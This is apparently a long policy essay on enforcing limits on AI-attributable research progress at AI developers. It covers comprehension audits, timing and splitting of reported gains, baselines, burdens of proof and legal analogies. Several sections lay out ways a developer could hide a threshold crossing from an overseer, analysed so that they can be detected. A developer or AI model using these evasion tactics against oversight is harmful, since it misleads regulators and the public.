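Auditors grade each contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. With a conditional pass, a manager gets a deadline for fixing the gap in understanding. After a failure, the developer must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands the contribution. Repeated failures suspend the responsible unit's authority to release anything, and the unit must withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The procedure forbids punishing individuals for a poor grade, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't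 know.

A fictional example in the proposal shows why the auditors need follow-up questions. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The lead describes it fluently and says that it excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a crashed run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed. In a second example, an engineer admits that he never found the cause of a strange result, but he can list the plausible causes and say why he moved on. He passes with advice to be more careful, because the auditors grade understanding rather than good judgement.

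The proposal includes a table of how many random audits an overseer needs for a given chance of finding at least one failure. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
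| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a small burden for a company that trains leading models. For a three-month pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and system access.

The table's figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they miss 40% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and the overseer needs 29 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one. An overseer who finds one failure still knows little about how common failures are. If 4 of 17 contributions fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 50%. That range justifies a closer look but is far too wide for calculating how much of a developer's approval was nominal. Since a few changes often produce most of a model's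 improvement, an overseer with a limited budget should audit all the changes with the largest gains and a random sample of the rest.

### What a pass leaves open

The main weakness of a comprehension audit under an attribution limit is that understanding a result doesn't show who originated it. If an agent discovers a better training schedule and a researcher studies it for a week until she can explain every step, she passes the audit, but the gain is still AI-attributable. Another researcher might think of a new method herself and have agents write 50,000 lines of code that she never reads. She could fail, although the idea was hers. An overseer who counted passes as human gains and failures as AI gains would then misattribute both results.

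The meeting could still help with attribution if the auditors also asked what the contributor expected before the agent's first result, which options she had already considered, and what she would have tried next without the agent. Her answers wouldn't prove the cause, but the auditors could compare them with her messages from that week.

The standard also applies to the team as a whole, so a contribution passes if at least one person can answer on each important point. That is sensible for a team project, but the person who signed may understand nothing as long as a colleague does. An overseer checking for nominal sign-off therefore has to question whoever gave the approval. The audit also doesn't test whether that person could have refused, so the auditors would need to ask what happened the last time someone refused.

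People can also rehearse their answers. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and evidence from the time of the work, and auditors may fail a team whose answers sound prepared. These measures should stop a single engineer from cramming the night before. They may not stop a company that faces hundreds of millions of dollars in delays, because it could have an AI write a briefing on every large change and drill staff on it each week. The staff would understand more, which is good for safety, but their fluent answers would make AI work look more human than it was. Protecting individuals from punishment doesn't help here, because the company gains from the pass.

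Nobody has tried the procedure at a leading developer yet. Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rubrics immature and want a pilot in which separate auditors agree on at least 90% of ratings. They also concede that if everyone passed the pilot, it wouldn't be clear whether people understood well or the test didn't work. Regulators already examine nuclear operators and aircraft pilots before trusting them with dangerous machines, which is an encouraging precedent, but engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

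### Hiring tools in New York

Lawmakers have already had to decide when a person's involvement means that a decision no longer counts as automated. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

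The city's rules define the phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights the output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. If a recruiter gives a candidate's score and her own impression equal weight, the law doesn't cover the tool, even if she saw the score first and it shaped her impression.

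Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the tools out of scope. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published documents is breaking the law.

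The agency in charge did little better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They didn't prove that these were violations, but a gap that large suggests the department wasn't looking very hard.

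A rule that lets an AI developer decide for itself whether its researchers exercised real discretion would probably lead to a similar lack of reports. The obvious fix is to require a report either way. If the developer claims that people were in charge of a piece of work, it should have to name them, describe what they decided and accept that someone may question them about it.

### Credit scores in the EU

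Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends, so that the decisions are not "solely" automated.

The EU's data protection authorities ruled out that reading in guidelines revised in 2018, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines therefore cover nominal sign-off by reviewers who don't understand what they are approving or can't refuse it. They also tell companies to record the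 degree of human involvement when they assess a system's risks, which gives regulators a record to check.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a harder case, in which one company produced an automated score and another formally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

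A rule on AI research could borrow this test. The overseer would compare what the AI recommended with what the developer did, rather than check who signed. If staff adopted 98 of 100 recommendations on which experiments to run, the overseer would treat the AI as having chosen the experiments. A developer could not easily evade the test by adding signatures, but the test can be unfair to a careful team with a very good AI, because that team would also accept most of the recommendations. The planted mistakes would help, since a careful team should reject most of them, however often it accepts the AI's other recommendations. The ruling concerns decisions about individual people and does not directly apply to AI research.

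### Patents reward a human name

Data protection law and patent law both give companies a reason to put a person's name on a machine's decision. In 2022 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human being can be an inventor. If an AI system conceived a training method with no human inventor, the developer can't patent it in the United States. A company that wants the patent therefore has to name a person, whether or not the company is close to an attribution limit.

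The US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. It withdrew a 2024 version that required a person to have made a significant contribution, judged by a test that courts designed for joint inventors. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary standard that a person must have conceived the invention. Conception means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

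A researcher can qualify as the inventor on a patent even if she forms a complete idea of the new method only after AI agents have run 5,000 experiments for her. A patent is therefore weak evidence that human insight caused a capability gain.

Patents could also discourage developers from keeping good records. A detailed log showing that an agent proposed the whole method could help a rival argue that no human conceived it and that the patent is invalid. A developer's lawyers might reasonably advise keeping fewer notes on what the AI suggested, and the overseer would lose the evidence it needs. This will rarely come up if leading AI companies keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them, as they may prefer to do. When a developer does apply for a patent, the overseer should compare the inventors named on the application with the developer's attribution report for the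 same work.

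## Checking when a gain was counted

A developer can credit AI with its full share of a gain and still stay under a limit by counting part of the gain in another reporting period. Suppose a rule allows AI to contribute 5 points a quarter, and it contributes 2, 10, 4 and 2 points over the four quarters of a year. The developer crosses the limit in the second quarter, but if it reports the 18 points as 4.5 a quarter, it appears to stay under the limit all year.

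A developer can't report gains evenly just by delaying them. Only 2 points had arrived by the end of the first quarter, so it would have to claim 2.5 points before it had them. A developer that only postpones gains can report 2, 5, 5 and 5 and carry one point into the next year, which is easier to defend. The table shows each version, with the total for the latest four quarters in brackets, and assumes that AI contributed nothing before the year began.

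| Quarter | As the gains arrived | Reported evenly | Reported late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 (2) | 4.5 (4.5) | 2 (2) |
| 2 | 10 (12) | 4.5 (9) | 5 (7) |
| 3 | 4 (16) | 4.5 (13.5) | 5 (12) |
| 4 | 2 (18) | 4.5 (18) | 5 (17) |

If the rule also sets a limit of 15 points over any four consecutive quarters, the developer crosses it by the end of the year in every version. A four-quarter limit of 20, four times the quarterly limit, would allow all 18 points. Under the limit of 15, a developer could still try to postpone more points into the following year, but the limit allows an average of only 3.75 points a quarter. If AI keeps contributing 4.5, the hidden backlog grows by 0.75 every quarter, so the developer can keep this up for long only if the gains later shrink.

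### Choosing the date

The date of a gain can be ambiguous even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published the system card on April 7. A rule that counted gains by calendar quarter would put this gain in the first quarter if it used the date of internal use, and in the second if it used the date of publication. If it used the date of general release, the gain would not have counted in either quarter, because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners.

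Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. If staff use such a model for research, it can speed up development of the next one even if customers never get access to it. A rule should therefore date a gain from the first internal test or internal use that showed it. This wouldn't penalize developers who delay a release for safety reasons, since the delay wouldn't change the figure.

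Holding back a technique is different from holding back a model. If agents discover a better training method in May and the developer first uses it in November, the method improved no model in between, so the gain arrived in November. The delay slowed the developer down, which is roughly what the limit is for. The overseer only needs to check that nobody used the method in the meantime, for example to train the model that runs the company's research agents.

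Anthropic's policy gives the company some control over when a gain is counted. A Risk Report covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of that determination. A slow determination, whatever the reason, therefore delays the public analysis.

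The order of releases can also affect a measured trend. Anthropic's index ignores models that don't beat the company's previous best. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend line, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out later, scored only about 1 point above the line and didn't affect the trend. If Opus 4.7 had come out first, both models would have counted, and the trend would have included an ordinary step just before the jump. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities, so the order probably had nothing to do with the index. Still, an overseer should plot every model by the date it first ran internally.

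### The model that helped and the model that benefited

A developer can also report a gain under the model that benefited, even though the AI help came from an earlier one. Anthropic used this distinction in April as one of four reasons for its denial: "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Mythos Preview couldn't have helped build itself, so Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the jump, the model it was assessing would not be responsible.

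Anthropic is right about the timing, but if a developer makes this argument in every report, AI's contribution is never counted, even if every report is accurate. Suppose model A helps to build model B, and B helps to build C. In its report on B, the developer credits the gain to A, which that report doesn't assess. The report on A came out before B existed, so it couldn't include the gain. The same thing happens with C, when the developer credits the gain to B.

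A rule can close this gap by counting all AI contributions to the developer's progress during the period, regardless of which models made them. It can also require a separate forecast of how much the newest model will speed up progress in the next period, which the overseer can later compare with the result.

Anthropic provided the basis for such a forecast when it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. Read literally, this means that making researchers 40 times as productive would only double the pace. In a formula like Greenblatt's, the exponent on researcher output would be about 0.19 instead of 0.55, and a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Even the twelvefold productivity that staff reported in October would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, below METR's central estimate of roughly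 2. Staff estimates are too unreliable to settle which figure was wrong, but an overseer with the April forecast on file would have had a specific number to ask about.

### Moving the baseline

Suppose a developer improved its models by 10 points a year before it had useful AI help, and AI raised this to 20. If next year's report uses this year's progress as the baseline, another 20-point gain will show no acceleration, even though AI still accounts for half of it.

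The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a comparison of this kind. Anthropic wrote that the model was above the historical trend line but roughly on the trend it had seen since Mythos Preview, and that this did not suggest "further acceleration". That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the newer trend is already twice as fast as progress without AI, which is the comparison Anthropic's policy uses. The company also relied on internal measures, many of them redacted from its public Risk Report, which it said showed no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". An overseer might ask how long a doubling has to last to be "sustained", since the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration doesn't use that word.

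Even a sensible change to the baseline can move the threshold a lot, as when Anthropic replaced its 2018–2024 baseline with its fastest progress without significant AI help. If yearly gains without significant AI help were 8, 10 and 15 points, doubling the average would take a 22-point year, while doubling the fastest would take a 30-point year. Using the fastest period makes sense because it avoids mistaking an ordinary good year for a feedback loop.

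The result also depends on the start date of the comparison. Anthropic got its range of 1.86 to 4.3 for the change in trend by moving the break between "before" and "after" across the three models that preceded Mythos Preview. It published the whole range, as an overseer should want. A developer that published only the lowest of the three results could cite a valid calculation and stay under 2.

US power plants have a similar freedom under New Source Review. The operator of a utility boiler may generally use any 24 consecutive months in the five years before an overhaul as its emissions baseline. This keeps a recession from making the baseline unusually low, but it also lets the operator choose the plant's dirtiest two years, which makes any later increase look smaller.

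Companies that change an accounting policy normally restate the previous year's figures so that investors can compare them. A developer that changes its baseline for progress without AI could likewise recalculate its earlier reports and publish both versions for a year. A permanent baseline would eventually be wrong, because progress without AI changes over time, but restating the old figures would show whether the change had erased a threshold crossing.

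### The cost of a rolling period

A rolling four-quarter limit solves the splitting problem but slows detection. In the first table, the gains, counted when they arrived, do not pass 15 points until the third quarter, one quarter after the developer breaks the quarterly limit. A single jump of 14 points with no gains before or after it never passes 15. The rule therefore needs the quarterly limit to catch jumps and the rolling limit to catch steady accumulation.

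Fixed calendar years would be simpler, but a developer could count 9 points in December and 9 in January and stay under 15 in both years. A rolling total would reach 18.

The rolling total also gives developers a reason to delay counting a gain until an older one drops out. Suppose a developer gained 10 points in spring and 1 in each of the next three quarters, for a total of 13. In winter it finishes another improvement worth 4 points. The total is 17 if the developer counts the improvement in winter, but only 7 if it waits a few weeks until spring, when the earlier 10 points have dropped out.

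A rule-writer could let old gains fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. If each gain lost 25% of its weight every quarter, the same delay would cut the total only from 10.5 to 8.9. But the gains in the first table would peak at 12.6, short of the limit of 15. The limit would have to fall to about 12 to catch them, and a developer whose AI steadily contributed a little over 3 points a quarter would eventually cross it. I expect most regulators to prefer a plain total that everyone can add up, and to look harder at whatever a developer counts just after a big gain drops out.

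### Cut-off tests

Financial auditors face the same problem at the end of each year. A company that has missed its sales target may record January's sales in December, and one that has already met its target may delay recording December's sales until January. Auditors test the cut-off between years by sampling sales from the days just before and after year-end and comparing the dates in the accounts with the delivery records.

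An overseer could check the timing of the largest improvements that the developer counted within, say, 30 days of the end of a quarter. For each, it would find the date of the first evaluation that showed the gain, the date on the saved copy of the model, and the day staff first used it. Six hours of an engineer's time per improvement might be enough if the logs exist.

Some delay is normal, because people want to confirm a result before reporting it. The overseer can learn more by comparing delays. If the developer takes an average of 12 days to count gains it credits to people and 60 days to count gains it credits to AI, the reason may be innocent, such as extra checks on AI work. The overseer should ask whether those checks took as long when the developer was nowhere near its limit.

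Cut-off tests only cover gains that the developer reported. Auditors look for missing bills by examining payments made after the year ended and checking which year each debt belonged to. An overseer can similarly trace each improvement in the next quarter's system cards and product announcements back to its first result. It can also match every large training run in the cluster logs to a model in a report. A run with no matching model may have failed, or it may have produced something like "Model 2".

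### Too many reports just under the limit

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for signs of manipulation across many companies. If no company manipulates its earnings, the number of small losses should be in line with the numbers of slightly larger losses and small profits. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, and the same pattern for small decreases and increases in earnings. They concluded that companies adjust their reports to avoid showing losses or decreases. A regulator could look for a similar cluster of reports just under an attribution limit.

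Accounting researchers have argued about the method ever since. Some tested whether companies produced the small profits by stretching accounting estimates, and couldn't confirm that this was the main cause. Others reanalysed company data from 1976 to 2010 with a different statistical technique, and much of the earlier significance disappeared. They also found that rounding could explain the pattern in how far profits missed analysts' forecasts. Degiannakis and colleagues used another technique that supports the 1997 reading, and they reject the theory that the gap comes from how researchers scale and sample the data. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) note that the size of the gap varies with the costs and benefits of meeting the benchmark, which would be unlikely if the gap were only a statistical accident.

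Even a real gap can have an innocent cause. *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses* (LSE Business Review, 2016) suggests that some companies plan for a small profit from the start. A developer might similarly ration its research agents to stay at 4.8 points, which would comply with the rule.

The bigger difficulty is that five developers filing quarterly would produce only 20 reports a year, far too few for the 1997 method. One figure just under a limit, such as Anthropic's private estimate of 1.97 in August, can't establish anything on its own.

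An overseer can check whether a developer's figures vary too little from quarter to quarter. Suppose an honest estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and the true gain is exactly 4.75 in each of four quarters. All four estimates would fall between 4.5 and 5 only about once in 650 tries. A developer that reports 4.5 every time is either measuring much more precisely than anyone else or adjusting the result, perhaps without realising it. The test works only if developers report actual estimates rather than "less than 5".

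### Splitting deposits and splitting projects

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, which tempts some customers to make several smaller ones. Banks must add up the cash transactions they know one customer made in a single day, even if the customer didn't mean to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also makes it a crime to split a transaction, or help someone split one, to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

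Purpose is hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had split his payment of a casino debt into cashier's cheques of just under $10,000 each, bought at different banks. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the jury was not required to find that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

The law also caught people who had nothing to hide. Some shopkeepers kept their deposits small because their insurance covered only $10,000 in cash. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general found that the money in most of the seizure cases it sampled had come from legal businesses. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures.

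Under an attribution limit, a rolling total adds up gains as a bank adds up deposits, without requiring proof of intent. The rule-writer can then keep an offence for deliberate splitting and use it rarely, for example when someone has written "hold this one until the quarter closes or we're over". The offence should also cover outside advisers, as the deposit law covers people who assist.

When a gain arrives in parts, adding up the parts doesn't settle which period it belongs to. Power-plant operators raise a similar question when they divide one overhaul into several projects. Two projects that each add 30 tons of sulphur dioxide a year are both below the 40-ton level at which a permit is required, but together they add 60. Under an interpretation that the Environmental Protection Agency published in 2009 and confirmed in 2018, the agency combines projects that are "substantially related",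 usually because one depends on the other technically or economically. Being done at about the same time isn't enough to make projects related. Projects three or more years apart count as separate unless evidence shows otherwise.

Suppose research agents finish one set of experiments in May, and the developer adds the results to its models in June (4 points), September (3) and December (3). If the later parts needed no new research, an overseer could treat all 10 points as one gain available to the developer in the second quarter. That would be harsh on a developer that left the later parts unused, so the rule should combine them only if someone tested or used the complete improvement in June. A three-year cut-off would be far too long for AI research, and one year, matching the rolling period, seems more reasonable.

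### Gains that a developer recognises late

A developer may not know how large a gain was until months later. When Anthropic followed up on staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different. In some cases, the full timeline made it unclear who or what deserved the credit. Anthropic admits that it looked mainly at positive claims, which biased the exercise. If it had examined gains first credited to people just as closely, some credit might have moved to the model. In November, Anthropic also disclosed that it had recognised a past speed-up only afterwards.

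Punishing every late correction would discourage developers from looking for errors. But ignoring late corrections rewards delay, because postponing a $900 million cost by a year is worth about $80 million to a company with a 10% cost of capital. A rule could require developers to re-estimate every large gain after six and twelve months, whatever cause they first gave. If a new estimate shows that a developer had already crossed the threshold, its duties would begin immediately and last as long as they would have if the gain had been counted on time, with no fine unless somebody concealed the gain. Anthropic has already committed in its policy to review some past decisions to use a model internally, in light of new information, but not its past attributions.

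The OECD's tax guidance, which many countries follow, lets tax offices use later results to challenge a price without penalizing companies for honest surprises. Suppose a company sells the rights to an unfinished drug to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country for $100 million, and the drug's later earnings imply that the rights were worth $250 million. The tax office can't easily know whether the original forecast was honest. Under the OECD's 2015 guidance on hard-to-value intangibles, the office may treat the later result as presumptive evidence that the price was too low. The company can rebut this by showing the forecasts it used and proving that the difference came from something it couldn't have foreseen, or from an unlikely outcome that it had weighed properly. The presumption doesn't apply if the later result would change the price by 20% or less.

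Under an attribution limit, the developer would file its estimate with a forecast. Suppose it attributes 4 points to AI and the other 6 to a one-off purchase of chips, and predicts that progress will slow once the chips are in place. A year later, compute is flat and progress hasn't slowed. The overseer would then presume that 4 was too low. The developer could reply that it had considered this outcome, or that a rival had published a technique it couldn't have expected.

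The tax rule doesn't transfer perfectly, because a drug's earnings are in the accounts, while the cause of next year's progress is as uncertain as the cause of this year's. Fast progress in 2027 might come from better agents released in 2027 and reveal nothing about 2026. So a re-estimate of the original gain, using an ablation or a complete timeline, should count for more than the later trend. The 20% margin is also awkward near a limit, since a reported 4.5 could rise to 5.2 without triggering the presumption. Late corrections are also less effective, because an overseer can't undo a year of research the way a tax office can collect unpaid tax with interest.

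The method should also guard against hindsight. When Anthropic introduced its index, it recalculated the trend at each past release date using only the data it would have had at the time. An overseer can ask for the same calculation on a disputed gain. If the data available in June already showed a crossing, the developer needs to explain why it reported none. If the crossing appears only when data from December is included, the error was probably honest.

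## Who should have to prove the cause, and to what standard

An overseer may check the compute meters, question the reviewers and trace the dates, and still not know whether AI contributed 7 or 10 points of a gain. The rule therefore needs to specify which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

*Economics of Evidence and Proof* distinguishes the legal burden of production, which determines who must present evidence on a disputed fact, from the burden of persuasion, which concerns how certain the judge must be. A rule-writer can split persuasion into two further questions, who loses if the overseer remains unsure and how convincing the evidence has to be (the standard of proof). For example, a rule could make the developer produce its training logs but still make the overseer persuade a tribunal that the developer probably crossed the limit.

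The choice of who produces evidence doesn't depend on the standard of proof. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, imagine a videotape that shows whether a defendant was careless. Both sides have it, and both expect the judge to rule against the defendant if nobody plays it. A careful defendant would therefore play it, so if nobody does, the judge can conclude that the defendant was careless, whether the standard is 1% or 99%. Grossman's and Milgrom's models rely on the same inference from silence.

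### Costs of evidence and costs of error

In Hay and Spier's model, the side with the burden of production presents evidence only when the evidence helps it, and the other side presents nothing. Evidence therefore costs least if the overseer has the burden whenever

chance of a crossing × overseer's cost of proving it < chance of no crossing × developer's cost of disproving it

Suppose, with invented figures, that proving a crossing would cost the overseer $20 million and disproving one would cost the developer $5 million. If the chance of a crossing is 5%, the expected cost is $1 million with the burden on the overseer and $4.75 million with the burden on the developer. If the chance is 30%, the expected costs are $6 million and $3.5 million. The burden should move to the developer once the chance passes 20%.

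The overseer also has to search for evidence. A developer knows which of its files are useless, but an overseer can't take its word for that and may have to read them all. Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to explain why American taxpayers generally bear the burden of proof in tax court, even though the government claims the money. Taxpayers have better access to evidence about their own finances.

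In the model, both sides know what the evidence contains and the evidence is conclusive, so the burden affects who pays for evidence but the right side always wins. Under an attribution limit, a developer's ablations may be inconclusive and the developer itself may not know the cause, so the burden also decides close cases. The rule-writer therefore has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

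Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares the value of preventing harmful acts with the cost of discouraging harmless ones. For decisions about future conduct, such as licences, he argues that the necessary proof should depend on the size of the possible harm. A simplified version of his reasoning works for an attribution limit. Suppose the duties that follow a crossing cost society B whether or not the developer really crossed, and prevent a harm H only if it did. If p is the probability of a crossing, the duties are worth imposing when

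pH > B, or p > B/H

The table uses the earlier invented cost of $900 million for B. It treats "clear and convincing" evidence as 75% certainty, which Kaplow mentions as a loose reading.

| Who must prove its case, and how well | Duties apply when the chance of a crossing is above | Harm that would justify this cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer, by clear and convincing evidence | 75% | $1.2 billion |
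| Overseer, as more likely than not | 50% | $1.8 billion |
| Developer, as more likely than not | 50% | $1.8 billion |
| Developer, by clear and convincing evidence | 25% | $3.6 billion |

The two middle rows match because, at a 50% standard of proof, moving the burden of persuasion changes the outcome only in exact ties. A rule-writer who wants different outcomes has to raise the standard or change who must produce the evidence.

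Nobody has a reliable figure for H, the harm from a crossing. People who expect a crossing to lead to catastrophe will accept weak proof, and people who expect little harm will want strong proof or no limit. But cheap duties need less proof than expensive ones. If extra monitoring costs $90 million and prevents half of a $1.8 billion harm, it is worth imposing when the chance of a crossing is at least 10%. A $900 million halt that prevents all of the harm needs a chance of at least 50%. A rule can therefore require less proof for monitoring than for a halt.

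### The overseer must prove a crossing

Under the design most favourable to developers, the overseer must gather the evidence and show that the AI-attributable gain exceeded the limit. If it can't, no duties apply.

The best argument for a high standard of proof is that the power to stop a company's research is dangerous. Kaplow thinks a high evidence threshold may be especially valuable when a government could use the legal system against its opponents, because the government can concentrate its resources on a few targets. IFP similarly wants any policy on automated research to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

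Another argument for putting the burden on the overseer concerns incentives. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) finds that when a dispute concerds one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party maximises the dispute's effect on that conduct. Part of the reason is that having to prove innocence reduces the gain from complying. With the figures above, a developer that has to spend $5 million on proof gains $895 million from staying under the limit, instead of $900 million. Putting the burden on the overseer avoids this loss, but the advantage is small and depends on the overseer being able to prove real crossings. If the overseer can prove only one in ten, staying under the limit saves the developer an average of $90 million.

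American customs law shows that a rule can do little when officials have to build each case. According to *The Future of Forced Labor* (2025), from 1930 through the 1980s the customs service considered only 60 to 75 possible bans on goods made with forced labour, and adopted eight. It blocked no imports from 2000 to 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* reports that some observers partly blame this record on targeting individual producers, since products are hard to trace to specific facilities. However, CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* says that Congress also had to remove other barriers to enforcement in 2015, so the burden of proof wasn't the only problem.

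A heavy burden of proof can also change which cases an overseer pursues. Kaplow points out that officials who care about their success rate may respond to a higher standard by bringing fewer cases. An agency that loses one expensive case over the cause of a capability gain might not bring another for years.

### The developer must prove that it stayed under

Alternatively, the developer could bear the whole burden of proof, as a drug company does when it must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The developer runs the experiments, keeps the logs, and can choose to run an ablation soon after the work is done. Having to prove its case would also give it a reason to collect evidence it otherwise wouldn't.

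Honest developers may fail this standard. If a developer's interval had the same proportions as METR's for Anthropic's scores (1.5 to 2.8, around 1.9), its upper end would be under 2 only if the best estimate were below about 1.36. A developer with an estimate of 1.5 would fail, so a limit of 2 would in effect be a limit of about 1.36. The same developer would pass under a more-likely-than-not standard.

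Developers could also object that they can't prove a negative, but sometimes a rule can turn the negative into a positive claim that they can prove. Courts make a debtor prove that he has paid because he can produce a receipt, while the lender would struggle to prove that no payment arrived. An AI developer could create similar evidence by randomly assigning a few research projects to teams that use only the tools of the baseline year. If those teams progress almost as fast as the others, the developer has evidence that AI contributed little.

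That evidence has gaps. Teams without the new tools could still benefit from ideas that other teams found with AI, which would make AI's contribution look smaller than it was. A developer that never ran the comparison also can't recreate it afterwards. When no experiment could answer the question, a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer imposes the duties under uncertainty. That is defensible when the duty is monitoring, but much harder to defend when it is a halt.

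### Presuming a crossing from visible signs

The rule could also start with the burden on the overseer and shift it to the developer once the overseer shows two facts, such as a capability gain well above the developer's earlier trend and heavy use of AI in the research that led to it. The overseer would then presume that the developer had crossed the limit unless the developer proved another cause.

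Courts already reason this way when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient. A careful surgeon would almost never do that, so the court makes the surgeon produce evidence of care. Hay and Spier show how strong a sign of a violation should be before the burden shifts to the defendant. If people obey a rule 90% of the time and the plaintiff's evidence costs 50% more than the defendant's, the plaintiff should keep the burden unless the sign is at least six times as likely after a violation as without one.

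Suppose that developers cross the attribution limit in 5% of reporting periods, and that the two triggers appear together in 80% of those periods and 10% of the others. When the overseer sees both triggers, the chance of a crossing rises from 5% to about 30%. With the costs used earlier, the burden of proof should move to the developer when that chance reaches 20%, so it should move in this case.

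The triggers must be easier to observe than the cause. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines one threshold as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. An overseer can't observe either loss, and the paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". But it also lists possible indicators, including how much code agents write and whether agents can do tasks that take researchers weeks. An overseer could test the second directly.

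Triggers stop being informative once everyone meets them. Anthropic already rates over 90% of its research at level 3 or above on the automation scale, so a trigger set at level 3 would always be on. If the two triggers appeared in half of the periods without a crossing, seeing them would raise the estimated chance of a crossing only from 5% to about 8%. The rule-writer would have to keep moving the AI-use trigger, or use the growth of agent compute instead of its level.

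Developers may also redefine the metric. A company could drop a benchmark on which it had improved sharply, or tune its models less for the tests that the overseer uses. The overseer can set the list of tests before each period begins and keep some of them private. A developer that replaces a test can report results on both the old and new tests for a year, as it would after changing its baseline. These measures make it harder to hide a jump, but they can't help if models score near the maximum on all the tests.

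The rule must also specify how much of the burden of proof shifts to the developer. In American discrimination cases, once employees have shown suspicious unequal treatment, the employer must produce evidence of another reason, but the employees still have to persuade the court. A similar presumption would accomplish little under an attribution limit, because almost any developer could find a researcher who remembers having the idea. To be effective, the presumption must also shift the burden of persuasion to the developer.

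### How two presumptions have worked

Since June 2022, the US has presumed under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of western China, or by a company on a government list. According to CBP, the US customs agency, the goods may not enter the country unless the importer follows official guidance, answers every inquiry and shows by clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour was involved. In a ruling on a similar presumption about North Korean workers, CBP said this standard generally requires a claim to be "highly probable".

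CSIS reports that CBP had detained 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion by August 2025. According to RTTNews, CBP had denied entry to more than 10,000, worth almost $900 million. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) puts the number of shipments at more than 18,000 by early 2026.

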